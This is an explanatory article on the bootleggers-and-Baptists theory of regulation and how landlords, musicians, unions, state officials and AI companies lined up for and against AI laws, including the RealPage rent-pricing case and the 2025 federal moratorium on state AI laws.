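# Industry coalitions for and against AI safety regulation outside the technology sector

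## The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory of regulation

Landlords, insurers, publishers, labour unions and chipmakers now lobby lawmakers about artificial intelligence (AI). Most do not build AI models, and few share the worries of campaigners for safer models. Yet they often seek the same decision as the campaigners, or the same law with one clause changed. Economists usually explain such alliances with a theory that the American economist Bruce Yandle set out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983).

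The name comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptist churches supported these laws because they thought selling alcohol on Sundays was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they had no legal competitors on those days. In the theory, a bootlegger is any group that supports a rule because it profits from it, and the term does not imply wrongdoing. A Baptist is any group that supports a rule for its stated public or moral purpose. Groups that press for the same decision from different motives form a mixed coalition, whether or not they coordinate.

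### AI safety regulation and the rules around it

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and AI systems that escape human control. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain in *Mapping AI Policy* that the press calls all of them "AI legislation".

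The core of AI safety regulation is a small group of laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires developers of these models to disclose how they handle severe risks, and New York's RAISE Act has stricter rules on reporting incidents. Less central are liability rules, which determine who pays when an AI system does harm, and workplace rules on how employers may use AI to hire, monitor or replace people. This outer group also includes limits on software that sets prices, copyright rules on the books and music used to train models, and export controls, through which governments limit sales of advanced AI chips to particular countries.

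Industries outside the technology sector have money at stake mostly in these outer rules, and these are the rules on which they side with safety campaigners. Some of the rules reduce hazards. For example, making developers pay for harm gives them a reason to prevent it. But a publisher's claim for royalties is not a safety measure, even if a safety group signs the same letter. The outer rules therefore matter here only where they reduce a hazard or help decide what happens to the frontier laws.

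### Yandle's argument

Yandle had spent years studying rules that cost a great deal and achieved little. One required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. He thought regulators wrote such rules because they didn't understand economics and needed to be taught it. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, where he reviewed regulations proposed by other agencies. He found that many of the regulators already understood economics. He was even more surprised that some industry representatives feared the economists would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

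To explain this, Yandle dropped the assumption that regulators try to limit the cost to society. He assumed instead that they try to limit their own risk of making a mistake, the work of enforcement and the anger of legislators whose local industries suffer. A simple, uniform rule is easy for them to write and enforce, whatever it costs everyone else. Industry and labour want protection from competition, new technology and losses. A Sunday closing law suits the churches, the bootleggers and the officials who administer it, and harms only the bar owners and their customers. Yandle thought such bargains were most likely to succeed where a broad public concern, such as concern about alcohol, gives politicians a reason to act.

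He also concluded that rules made this way are hard to remove, since both groups will defend what they worked to get. Susan Dudley, another economist with long experience in government, reached a similar view after studying the first eighteen months of Donald Trump's first presidency. Her *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) argues that coalitions often had reason to resist particular acts of deregulation, even though companies said they wanted less regulation.

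*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), which Yandle published sixteen years after his first article, stated the claim more precisely: social regulation, meaning rules on matters such as health, safety and the environment, lasts when two different groups demand it. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public. They also watch over enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. For example, a church that reports a bar for opening on Sunday protects the bootlegger's trade. The bootleggers put part of their expected profit into the political campaign.

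The two groups disagree over details. A ban on drinking on Sundays would serve the Baptists' purpose better than a ban on selling alcohol, but no bootlegger would support it, because bootleggers want fewer competitors and just as many drinkers. A rule's clauses are therefore better evidence of bootlegger influence than its stated aim.

Yandle named some clues that a rule favors particular firms. One is that the rule prescribes a technology instead of setting a target and letting each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. This gives an advantage to a company that already uses the prescribed equipment or holds the patent. Other clues are lighter duties for existing plants than for new ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt firms that were in business before the rule. His main example is the 1977 American rule that required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers even if they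 burned low-sulfur coal.

These clues can mislead in both directions. Refitting an old plant can cost far more than building a new one to a higher standard, so an exemption may have a legitimate reason. A bootlegger can also profit from a rule that contains no suspicious clause. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal regulators closed millions of acres of forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had hired biologists to search for owl habitat on land it did not own. It had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but more than five million acres of federal timberland also became unavailable, and lumber prices rose sharply. The company's profit for one quarter was $86.6 million, up 81% from a year earlier.

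### The theories behind it

Yandle's account rests on an older one about which groups lobby. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each of them would benefit without contributing. A large group organises only if something compels its members to contribute or rewards those who do. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise without either, and Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. Later writers tend to omit his point that business as a whole is itself a large group, and that it had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws even though single industries win tariffs and tax loopholes.

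Suppose a rule costs each of ten million people $2 and brings each of five firms $3 million. The public loses $20 million and the firms gain $15 million, so society loses $5 million overall. Nobody will spend an afternoon reading a bill to save $2, but each firm would pay up to $3 million to secure the rule. If a lobbying campaign costs $1 million, any one of the firms would find it worth running alone, even though the rule leaves society poorer.

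George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, described regulation as a good that industries seek and political parties supply. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry", which provides votes and resources in return. An industry seldom asks for cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. It prefers limits on entry, fixed prices, or measures against competing products. His evidence included the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks had looser limits, as did states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced little competition from trucks. But states with good roads also had looser limits, as would be expected if legislatures cared only about their roads. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory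 of Economic Regulation"*, similarly object that Stigler's evidence did not rule out the public-interest explanation, and that he exaggerated the power of business.

The economist Sam Peltzman explained in 1976 why no group wins everything. Politicians need consumers' votes as well as producers' support, and each further favour to an industry angers more of the people who pay for it. They therefore choose a policy somewhere between what the industry wants and what its customers want, which serves part of the public interest. Yandle called his own theory a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman, one that explains how a public-interest argument can serve a private interest. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022), Peltzman later offered a less absolute reading of Stigler, in which a rule may do good on balance and still restrict competition. Large drug companies, for example,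 can afford to prove a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can.

A company can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983) observed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals and cost the firm that wanted it almost nothing. The firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a compulsory safety test adds $1 per unit to a large producer's costs and $4 per unit to its small competitors' costs. If some of the competitors then cut output and the price rises by $3, the large producer earns $2 more on every unit it sells. Such a test may still be a good idea, since the same regulation may benefit consumers and enrich a group of producers, as Salop,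 Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) point out in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*.

Outside industries that lobby on AI seldom compete with AI developers in quite this way. Stigler mentions a better model for them in passing, the butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine and encourage the baking of bread. AI is a cheaper substitute for session musicians and translators, as margarine is for butter. Chipmakers benefit from AI as butter producers do from bread, because every new model increases the demand for chips. One can make a fair guess at which AI rules a group will like just by knowing whether AI replaces what the group sells or increases demand for it.

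### How an ally can strengthen a rule and distort it

Bootleggers can fund the Baptists' campaign as well as support the same rule. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, modeled this choice mathematically and found that bootleggers do best to pay the Baptists something unless a certain set of conditions holds.

A bootlegger with a budget for influence can spend each dollar on its own lobbyists or give it to a church. Legislators discount the pleas of a company that stands to profit, so beyond some point a dollar buys more influence if the church spends it. (The donation would have no effect if the church then raised a dollar less from its own members.) The model describes incentives and is not evidence that any particular campaigner takes industry money. What Shogren calls a "moral smoke screen" also makes it hard for researchers to separate public-spirited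 lobbying from self-interested lobbying, and they may well underestimate how much is self-interested.

Such an ally can strengthen a safety rule or distort it, and often does both at once. It strengthens a rule that reduces a hazard by making the rule more likely to pass, stricter, or better enforced. It distorts a rule by changing the terms to serve itself, so that the rule reduces the hazard less or adds needless expense.

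If a rule would prevent 100 units of harm and campaigners have a 10% chance of passing it alone, its expected value is 0.10 × 100, or 10. Suppose an industry's support raises that chance to 50%, but the changes it demands in return reduce the rule's value to 60. The expected value then triples to 0.50 × 60, or 30. The alliance helps the campaigners as long as the altered rule is worth more than 20, since a 50% chance of 20 has the same expected value as the original rule. More generally, the alliance helps when the fraction of the rule's value that remains after the changes is greater than the old chance of passage divided by the new one.

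This calculation assumes a single attempt. If campaigners could bring the full rule back every year for ten years, with the same 10% chance each time, they would have a 65% chance of passing it, for an expected value of about 65. The altered rule, at 50% a year, would almost certainly pass within the decade, but it is worth only 60. Holding out then looks slightly better if ten years of delay does no harm, but the delay could do a great deal of harm with a technology that changes every few months. Yandle's point about repeal also applies, because once the altered rule is law, the ally will defend the clauses it profits from, and the campaigners may never recover the missing 40.

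### The theory applied to AI companies

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to regulate his own industry. He proposed an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licence of a developer who failed to meet safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also argued for licensing and compared it to a driving test. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called AI too important not to regulate.

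Yandle described the pattern in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, an essay for the libertarian magazine Reason. Altman's warnings supplied the Baptist's moral appeal, and Yandle allowed that they might be sincere. But a licence would also protect companies already in the market, and OpenAI would help set the standards for later entrants, so on this reading it plays both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Yandle worried in particular about regulatory "sandboxes", where companies test new products alongside officials, because competitors could use them to learn one another's plans and form something like a cartel.

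The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has since assigned the roles to separate groups, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that such alliances need not be cynical, since people inside an industry may share the advocates' fears. It argues that the developers want relief from competition. Five or six companies have traded the lead, about ten more are close behind, and the price of a model of a given quality has fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Compliance costs that fall hardest on small firms would reduce this competition. Lawmakers also depend on the developers to explain the technology, which gives the companies a chance to shape definitions in their own favour. R Street would rather leave much of the governing to private standard-setters and insurers.

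All this establishes a motive, but R Street does not identify a clause in an enacted AI law that moved costs from large developers to small ones. Such a clause would be the evidence to look for, since the theory holds that bootleggers benefit from a law's details. California's and New York's frontier laws are evidence against such a shift because their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers.

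Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (June 2026) attacked OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, among others. But the suspicion has spread well beyond free-market circles. Writing from the left, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want those two companies to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

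### Whether the theory can be tested

Almost every rule makes somebody richer, so a determined reader can find a bootlegger behind any law once it has passed. A theory that fits every outcome doesn't explain any of them. OpenAI's lobbying illustrates the problem. When Altman asked for licensing, critics saw a company seeking protection from competition. When OpenAI lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high-risk" class, which carries strict duties, critics saw a company avoiding costs. Both readings may be correct, but nobody could have predicted either position from the theory.

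Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought Stigler's version of the theory was the most promising account of regulation available, but called it "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". Under the theory, an industry with few firms should win favourable rules because it can organise easily, but so should an industry with thousands of firms, because it has the votes. American carmakers were few and had many employees, yet they failed to prevent safety and emission controls. A defender of the theory can reply that such a concentrated industry had little need of the government's help. Posner also objected to treating the whole public as one more interest group, because this turns the theory into the public-interest theory it was meant to replace. Shogren's smoke screen makes the theory even harder to test, since an analyst who finds no bootlegger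 can always say that the money is well hidden.

Analysts can make the theory testable by stating beforehand who will gain from a proposed rule, roughly how much, and through which clause. Several findings would then count against it. A group might oppose a rule that would make it money, or back one that costs it money and brings no advantage over anyone else. A business ally might help to pass a law but take no interest in its details. A safety rule might pass and endure with no financial beneficiary behind it. This last finding would be the strongest evidence against the theory, because Yandle insists that durable rules need both groups. In a 2014 book, he and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, compared moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to a becalmed sailboat. The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers?* quotes this comparison and comments that bootleggers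 would do better alone than Baptists would.

Salop and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in monopoly profits, one can reject the rent-seeking explanation, which is that firms wanted the rule because they would profit from it. This would not prove that lawmakers acted for the public good. For allies outside the regulated industry, the check must also cover other ways to profit, such as harm to a substitute for their product.

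Arkansas's fights over alcohol sales come close to an experimental test of the theory, with actual churches and liquor sellers. Counties vote on whether to allow sales, and a proposal reaches the ballot only if 38% of registered voters sign a petition. With that much support it nearly always passes, so opponents have to stop it earlier, in court, and need money for lawyers. Jeremy Horpedahl (2021), writing for the Cato Institute, studied these campaigns county by county. In Sharp County in 2008, one opposition committee raised about $18,000, nearly all of it from churches, and another raised $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the Missouri border. Together they spent 94.5% of the money on legal fees and had enough signatures thrown out to keep the question off the ballot. In 2012 the liquor stores did not take part. The churches raised about $11,000, spent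 most of it on advertising, and lost. Of the eleven counties that had legalised sales since 2006, only one had faced a large opposition campaign funded by liquor sellers, and a rival campaign backed by Walmart outspent it by more than four to one.

The pattern is what Yandle would have predicted, but liquor stores may just put money into the fights they expect to win. Telling the two explanations apart would take statistical tests across many coalitions. No one knows why the stores stayed out of the 2012 fight, when keeping Sharp County dry should have been worth as much to them as it was four years earlier. Horpedahl says they must no longer have seen the fight as in their interest, which is the kind of explanation Posner criticized.

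## Landlords, musicians and the 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a clause to a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The proposal became known as the AI moratorium. It was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Large technology companies had asked for a similar measure. The main associations of apartment landlords also supported the moratorium, because cities had begun to ban the software that many landlords used to set rents.

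### Software that sets rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations. Landlords who used its main products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, agreed to share private records with it, including the rents tenants paid after discounts, the length and status of each lease, and the number of people who had applied to live in a building. RealPage updated the records nightly, and they were far more detailed than anything a competitor could learn from advertisements, according to the complaint published in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025).

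RealPage trained statistical models on the pooled records to predict how likely people were to apply for an apartment or renew a lease. Each day, the software combined these predictions with current data from competing buildings to produce a price for a particular building.

Suppose two neighbouring buildings each have ten empty apartments in a slow month. Each owner would normally cut the rent from $2,000 to $1,900, for fear that the other will do it first. If both instead follow a program that has access to both buildings' records and recommends $1,980 to each, neither loses tenants to the other and every new tenant pays $80 more, even if the owners never speak. *Data debate* (Boisseau, 2025) quotes the law professor Wentong Zheng, who compares this to an old case about cinemas. A film distributor wrote to several chains asking them to charge a minimum ticket price. Because each chain knew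 that the others had received the same request, the court found a tacit agreement among them.

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had illegally shared sensitive information and agreed to let one program align their prices, and that RealPage's store of data kept other software companies from competing. The evidence included a RealPage vice president's remark about the "greater good in everybody succeeding" and a landlord's description of another RealPage product as "classic price fixing".

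RealPage denied wrongdoing and pointed out that landlords could ignore its recommendations. It testified that landlords accepted only about 35% of them, while former employees had told the news organisation ProPublica that the figure was nearer 90%. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for this kind of software, but it told the court that the software covered less than 30% of rental apartments. Both figures may be right, since many landlords use no such software. The developer Nathan Collier told Boisseau that he had tried RealPage in one building and dropped it because the fee, about $3 per apartment a month, probably cancelled out any benefit. A White House study nonetheless estimated that pricing algorithms had cost American renters almost $4 billion in 2023.

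RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 on terms described in the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend prices. RealPage may still train its models on such data, but only if the data are at least a year old and do not come from leases still in force. It must match any built-in limit on price cuts with an equal limit on increases, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. Gail Slater, then the department's antitrust chief, stressed that the deal avoided a costly trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. Critics quoted by Common Dreams called it lenient because RealPage paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing.

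A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Renters did receive money from a separate class action, in which a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states are still pursuing RealPage and argue that the federal deal does not resolve their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

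In October 2025 New York and California became the first states to restrict pricing software by law. New York barred landlords from using it to set rents. California's law covers every industry and prohibits companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or from coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. RealPage challenged New York's law as a restriction on free speech, and a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked it, finding the company "marginally" likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*.

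### From a dispute about rent to an interest in all AI law

Neither state had acted when the moratorium appeared, but some cities had. San Francisco banned algorithmic rent-setting in September 2024, and eight more cities followed in roughly the first seven months of 2025, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against 'Rent-Setting' Software* (2025). Seattle set a fine of $7,500 for each time a landlord used the software to price an apartment. Colorado's legislature passed a statewide ban, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it in May 2025. Many other states had bills pending.

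RealPage could fight these laws one at a time. It sued Berkeley, California, which suspended its ban to avoid the legal costs. In Virginia it registered several lobbyists during 2025, two of them to work on algorithmic pricing, according to *RealPage Inc*, a page on VPAP, a website that tracks money in the state's politics. But a federal clause could have blocked such laws in every city and state at once.

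The House clause covered laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The last term was the one that mattered to landlords, because the bill defined it to include any process based on statistics, data analytics or machine learning that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Software that recommends rents fits that definition whether or not anyone would call it AI. So does software that uses a score to rank job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits.

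The moratorium had a better public argument than a bill protecting only rent-setting software, which few politicians would want to defend during a housing shortage. Bisnow's *'Big, Beautiful Bill' Could Preempt State, Local Bans On Rent-Setting Algorithms* reported that the moratorium's supporters said conflicting state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. In Yandle's terms, people who sincerely believed this were the Baptists, and landlords who wanted to keep their software were the bootleggers. Although Yandle wrote about groups that want a regulation and this coalition wanted to prevent it, the two kinds of supporter needed each other in the same way.

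The clause landlords supported would also have kept California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later in 2025, from taking effect, though landlords had no obvious interest in frontier AI. In a letter Bisnow quoted, lawmakers from seven states warned that the clause would override laws making AI companies liable for catastrophic damage.

The landlords probably stood to gain less than their critics feared. Price-fixing is illegal under federal antitrust law, which the clause did not affect, so the lawsuits against RealPage would have continued. Eric Dunn of the National Housing Law Project, a tenants' legal group, told Shelterforce that those lawsuits would matter more than the local bans. The moratorium would mainly have protected landlords from city fines and from the state bills then in progress.

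### What the lobbying records prove

Real-estate groups had been increasing their lobbying spending for years before the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The National Multifamily Housing Council (NMHC), which represents large apartment owners, spent $4.8 million on federal lobbying in 2020 and about $9 million in 2024. Bisnow had earlier reported that the National Apartment Association (NAA) increased its spending from roughly $1.5 million in 2019 to $2.2 million in 2023. Many accounts of the moratorium nevertheless mention the NMHC's increase alongside the AI clause in a way that implies one explains the other.

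American lobbying law also requires only a quarterly total, with no breakdown by subject. NMHC's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June lists the House clause and the Senate's version alongside housing tax credits, flood insurance, refrigerants, parcel delivery and dozens of other subjects. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the money went on AI, and the filing does not record which side NMHC took on the clause.

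On 14 May 2025, three days after the clause barring state AI laws became public, NMHC, NAA and RETTC (2025) told the House committee responsible for it that they were "particularly supportive" of blocking burdensome state and local AI rules. RETTC, the Real Estate Technology and Transformation Center, is an affiliate of NMHC, and RealPage is one of its sponsors. On 26 June, NMHC, NAA and RETTC (2025) wrote to the Senate's leaders in support of the provision. These letters prove that the landlords backed the clause, but not that they wrote it.

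On 1 July, the day the Senate removed the moratorium, NMHC and NAA (2025) urged the House in a third letter to pass the rest of the bill. They praised its tax provisions and did not mention AI. The landlords would have liked the moratorium, but they evidently wanted the tax cuts more.

RealPage's own federal lobbying was much smaller. By August 2025, it had spent $130,000 that year on a firm that advised Congress on algorithmic pricing, according to the Revolving Door Project's *RealPage and Its Private Equity Owner Are Spending Big On Lobbying* (2025). The group, a critic of the company, had earlier found that RealPage hired its first federal lobbyists in early 2024. One of RealPage's lobbying firms, Akin Gump (2025), reported no activity for the company between April and June 2025, when Congress was debating the moratorium. RealPage's owner, the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, spent another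 $420,000 that year, but on lobbying about competition in housing. More than half of that went to lobbying the Justice Department, which was then suing RealPage.

The claim that RealPage was behind the clause began with The Lever, an investigative news site. The version in Jacobin, *Republicans Are Giving Rental Price-Fixing a Green Light* (2025), noted that the clause appeared after RealPage had "drastically scaled up its lobbying efforts". Unnamed congressional staff and advocates confirmed in the article that the clause would cover pricing software, but not that RealPage had asked for it. Two weeks later five senators, led by Elizabeth Warren, wrote to RealPage. The letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2025), correctly attributed to NMHC the rise in lobbying spending from $4.8 million to nearly $9 million, and asked RealPage for copies of any legislative text it had supplied.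 But her office's accompanying press release, *Warren, Senators Press RealPage on Multi-Million Lobbying Campaign* (2025), gave the same figures as RealPage's spending. RealPage replied that it "was not involved" in the provision, though it favoured a consistent national approach, according to Bisnow's *Senate Democrats Demand Answers About RealPage Lobbying Activity*.

The best evidence that landlords played a larger role is second-hand. CRE Daily's *Rent Algorithms Face Rollback Threat in GOP Tax Bill*, a newsletter's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that NMHC had helped to shape the provision through a bipartisan task force. The claim is plausible, and NMHC's president, Sharon Wilson Géno, was frank about the motive, saying the measure would make owners more confident that "they won't get sued". But OpenAI and Microsoft had already asked the Trump administration to override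 state AI laws, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also opposed such laws, so Congress would very likely have considered a moratorium even if no landlord had written to it.

### The opposition

The opponents had even less in common. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee emphasized their differences in a list of quotations titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The Teamsters, a union of truck drivers and other workers that has AI bills of its own, called the proposal a disaster for working people. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, feared that it would undo state laws against AI-generated child pornography. The National Fair Housing Alliance worried about consumers, while Encode, an AI safety group founded by students, worried about deepfakes and fraud.

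Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also opposed the moratorium, calling ten years "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that could transform the world in two. His position fits poorly with the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory. The moratorium would have freed both Anthropic and its competitors from state regulation, so on cost alone the company should have supported it. A defender of the theory could suppose that Anthropic expected state laws to burden its rivals more, but that would be an after-the-fact explanation.

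State officials were probably the most influential opponents. On 16 May a bipartisan group of state attorneys general, who enforce state law, told congressional leaders that the clause would affect hundreds of existing and proposed laws. They cited laws on rent-setting algorithms, misleading election videos, spam calls and the unauthorised use of a person's identity. Their letter is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), compiled for a hearing five days later. Attorneys general had their own interest in opposing the clause, since it would have taken away powers they use. So did state legislators, whose national association also objected. Officials defending their own authority can be as persistent as Yandle's bootleggers, who want money.

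The same collection shows how the interest groups divided. Republicans submitted sixteen documents, including the landlords' letter and others from chambers of commerce, start-up founders and technology associations. But one of the sixteen, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the committee to withdraw the proposal. Democrats submitted twenty-two, including documents from consumer groups, civil rights organisations, child-safety campaigners and a road-safety group. Civil rights and consumer groups sent their own joint letter, NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which called the clause's scope "sweeping".

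Some of the opposition came from the Republican Party's populist wing, which distrusts large technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri promised to fight the clause, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, campaigned against it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the bill, which the House passed by a single vote, but she later admitted that she had not known about the clause and said that she would otherwise have voted no.

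### Tennessee's voice law and the Senate vote

Musicians had a more direct stake. In 2023 an anonymous producer released a song with AI imitations of Drake's and the Weeknd's voices. Copyright protects a composition and a recording of it but not the sound of a voice, so a new song in an imitated voice might not infringe anyone's copyright.

Tennessee, home to Nashville's country music business, responded in March 2024 with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act. A state law passed a few years after Elvis Presley's death already gave people control over commercial uses of their name and likeness. The new act added their voice, whether recorded or simulated. It allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised imitation, and against anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce such imitations of a particular person. Record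 companies can sue on behalf of artists signed exclusively to them.

The part about software was the most exposed to the moratorium because it regulates an AI tool directly. Losing it would have hurt Nashville twice. Artists would have had no comparable federal law to fall back on, since Congress had not passed the NO FAKES Act, a bill to protect voices and likenesses nationwide. And technology companies would have had less reason to accept such a bill once the state laws were out of their way. (The industry's separate campaigns over copyright were about what developers may use to train their models.)

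Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican and a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, raised the problem in May. By June the Senate had rewritten the clause so that states wanting a share of certain federal broadband funds would have to refrain from enforcing AI laws. On 29 June Blackburn announced a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the commerce committee and led the push for the moratorium. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

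However, an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law that makes toolmakers liable for imitations burdens AI systems almost by definition, so companies could have argued in court that the exemption did not apply. Child-safety groups and conservative activists immediately attacked the deal for this reason. Blackburn withdrew from it the next day, saying the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

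Nashville's music industry does not appear to have been the decisive force, although Blackburn's opposition began with Tennessee's law and she changed her mind hours before the vote. The compromise exempted voice laws by name, and if the industry had been decisive, Cruz could have kept the deal alive by fixing the condition for those laws alone. But Blackburn cited children and conservatives as well as creators, and the exemption for children's safety had the same flaw.

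The Senate vote count also suggests that the music industry played a limited role. If all 47 Democrats and independents voted to remove the clause, they needed four Republicans. Blackburn was one, and Hawley, who had his own reasons, was another. Blackburn's defection may well have persuaded others, so the music industry can fairly claim part of the credit for the majority, but not for all 99 votes. Senators who expect to lose often join the winning side, and even the moratorium's chief advocate voted to remove it, so the total doesn't measure how many senators disliked the idea. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* attributes the defeat to state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties, who had campaigned since May.

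The musicians' effect on the substance is clearer, because they and Blackburn were the reason the text exempted laws protecting voices and likenesses. Tenants' groups had complained just as loudly, but rent-setting laws got no exemption because no senator whose vote was in doubt had made one a condition of support. If the compromise had held, artists might have kept much of their protection while the states' frontier AI laws were blocked.

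### The case for one national standard

Complying with fifty sets of state rules is a burden, especially for small companies. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, told the House committee in a letter that a start-up pays between $15,000 and $60,000 to comply each time a state adds or amends a privacy law. A very young company typically has about $50,000 a month to spend on everything, so five such changes in one year would use up six weeks to six months of its budget. The same expense would be negligible for a large developer, so a patchwork of state laws can put its smaller rivals at a disadvantage even if nobody intended that.

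Landlords make a similar argument. Kevin Donnelly, who runs RETTC, told Shelterforce that some providers of low-income housing avoid useful technology because they cannot handle the legal risk. In Minneapolis, council member Linea Palmisano voted against the city's ban on pricing software partly because she thought the software helped small landlords, who know less about the market than large ones. She also thought the state or federal government should handle the issue. State rules also pose a democratic problem in a national market, because California's rules can determine how companies build a product for people in Ohio, who had no vote on those rules.

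These arguments support replacing some state restrictions far more than others. Frontier laws such as SB 53 fall mainly on very large developers, which can afford to comply. Laws on automated decisions reach many more businesses, including those that only use a program they bought, so Engine's figures are more relevant to those laws.

But the moratorium would have blocked state AI laws first and left Congress to write a national standard later, if it could agree on one. The start-up founders who wrote to the House committee wanted a "reset" followed quickly by clear federal legislation. Yet companies that prefer no rules at all would have had little reason to bargain once states could no longer regulate AI, and Congress had already failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Amodei likewise objected that the country would have neither state action nor a federal policy as a backstop.

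Congress could also set a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy recommended to the committee. A floor protects people in states that would otherwise do nothing, but companies still face different rules in different places. A ceiling, which states may not exceed, gives companies uniform rules but blocks stricter state laws.

### The later attempts

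In a statement for a House hearing in September 2025, the landlord groups NMHC, NAA and RETTC asked for something narrower than the moratorium. They urged Congress to protect "end-users" of AI from undue liability and to provide safe harbours, meaning conditions under which a company cannot be held liable. This request fits their interests more closely because landlords are deployers of AI. A rule that moved responsibility from deployers to developers would protect landlords while leaving laws on frontier AI in place. It might strengthen those laws by exposing developers to greater liability, although landlords would then have less reason to check the software they buy.

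In November 2025 President Trump asked Congress to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were calling for national standards. The earlier opponents of preemption regrouped. Attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia wrote to congressional leaders, as did more than 250 organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the software organisation Mozilla and the environmental group Friends of the Earth. The organisations' letter, described in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), warned in a single sentence about rental prices, civil rights and the production of biological weapons. An actor who fears imitation and a campaigner who fears a pandemic would have found it much harder to agree on a law, but both could sign the letter because it asked only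 that Congress leave state laws alone.

Congressional leaders kept preemption out of the defence bill, so on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, but this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Officials were told to draft a federal law to replace state AI laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or states' own use of AI. Child-safety groups had thus won an explicit exemption that musicians and tenants had not.

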